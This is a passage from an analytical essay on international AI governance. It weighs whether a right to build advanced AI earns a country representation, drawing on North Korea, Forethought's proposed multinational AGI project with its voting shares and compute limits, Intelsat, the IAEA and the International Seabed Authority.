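North Korea's weapons brought it far less. The Security Council began imposing sanctions after its first test in 2006, and by 2017 had banned its exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped its imports of oil. The weapons did get its leader, Kim Jong Un, three meetings with Trump in 2018 and 2019, which the leader of a poor country of about 26 million people would be unlikely to have got otherwise. But the meetings were about North Korea's own weapons, and the country won neither relief from UN sanctions nor any say over general rules. It has had a vote in the General Assembly since it joined the UN in 1991, 15 years before its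 first test.

Advanced AI may bring a country influence more easily than nuclear weapons do, because a country can share a model without losing it. Other governments want to use China's open models, and in Shanghai Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". North Korea has nothing comparable to offer, and a country that trained a frontier model but kept it for its army would be closer to North Korea's position than to China's.

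### Forethought's international project

Some proposals would openly allot votes according to power. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan from the research organisation Forethought, would bring the most advanced AI development into one project, run by several governments, that would eventually build superintelligence. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

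Nine countries would be founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. China would not be a founder either, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse.

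Ownership would determine votes:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founding members would share 15 per cent.
- Countries that obey the project's limits would share 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population.
- Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies that bought shares would get no vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block a release, but no coalition could pass anything the United States opposed. Every founder would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

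Under this plan too, a country's seat does not depend on a right to build. Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its approval. Countries that stayed out would have to accept the same limit to remain "in good standing", and would then receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Both groups would accept the limit but only members would have influence over decisions, so a country would not earn a vote by giving up a right to build. The founders have more power because the United States trusts them or needs their factories.

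Forethought admits that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control over AGI. Its model is Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, began with about 61 per cent of the votes, and permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent. It is encouraging that the United States accepted a smaller share, but it did so partly because it needed other countries to use the satellites. A government that controlled a superintelligence might not need other countries, and the other founders' only leverage would then be their shutdown switches.

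### What a right to build adds

Governments can combine several grounds for representation in one institution. Each member of the IAEA has one vote in its General Conference, but 13 of the 35 seats on the agency's board go to countries chosen as the "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", worldwide or in their region. India has held one of these seats for decades without belonging to the NPT.

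The International Seabed Authority goes further. Its council has 36 members. Four seats are for major consumers or importers of seabed minerals, four for the largest investors in seabed mining and four for major exporters of the minerals. Six are for developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states, so a country can hold a seat without a coast from which to mine. The other 18 ensure a fair spread of regions. If the council cannot reach consensus, it can decide most matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, unless most members of any one group (consumers, investors, exporters or developing countries) object. An AI organisation could similarly let developers, chip-making countries and exposed countries each block a decision as a group.

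The rules effectively reserve a seat for the United States, which has never taken it because it has not ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea. No voting system can make a powerful country join, which is the best reason to give states developing advanced AI more votes than their numbers or populations justify. That reason would apply even if they had no right to develop it.

States therefore do not need a right to build to take part in AI governance. The right can still improve a state's bargaining position. In the worked example of a state deciding whether to join an agreement, the other members had to compensate it for a freedom they could not lawfully undermine. But the right helps only countries that could plausibly use it, such as a group of European countries able to train a frontier model together.

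A government that bases its claim to a seat on a right to build gives up the basis for that claim if it later agrees to a ban on superintelligence. Its exposure to harm from superintelligence would still be a reason for a seat as long as somebody might break the ban.
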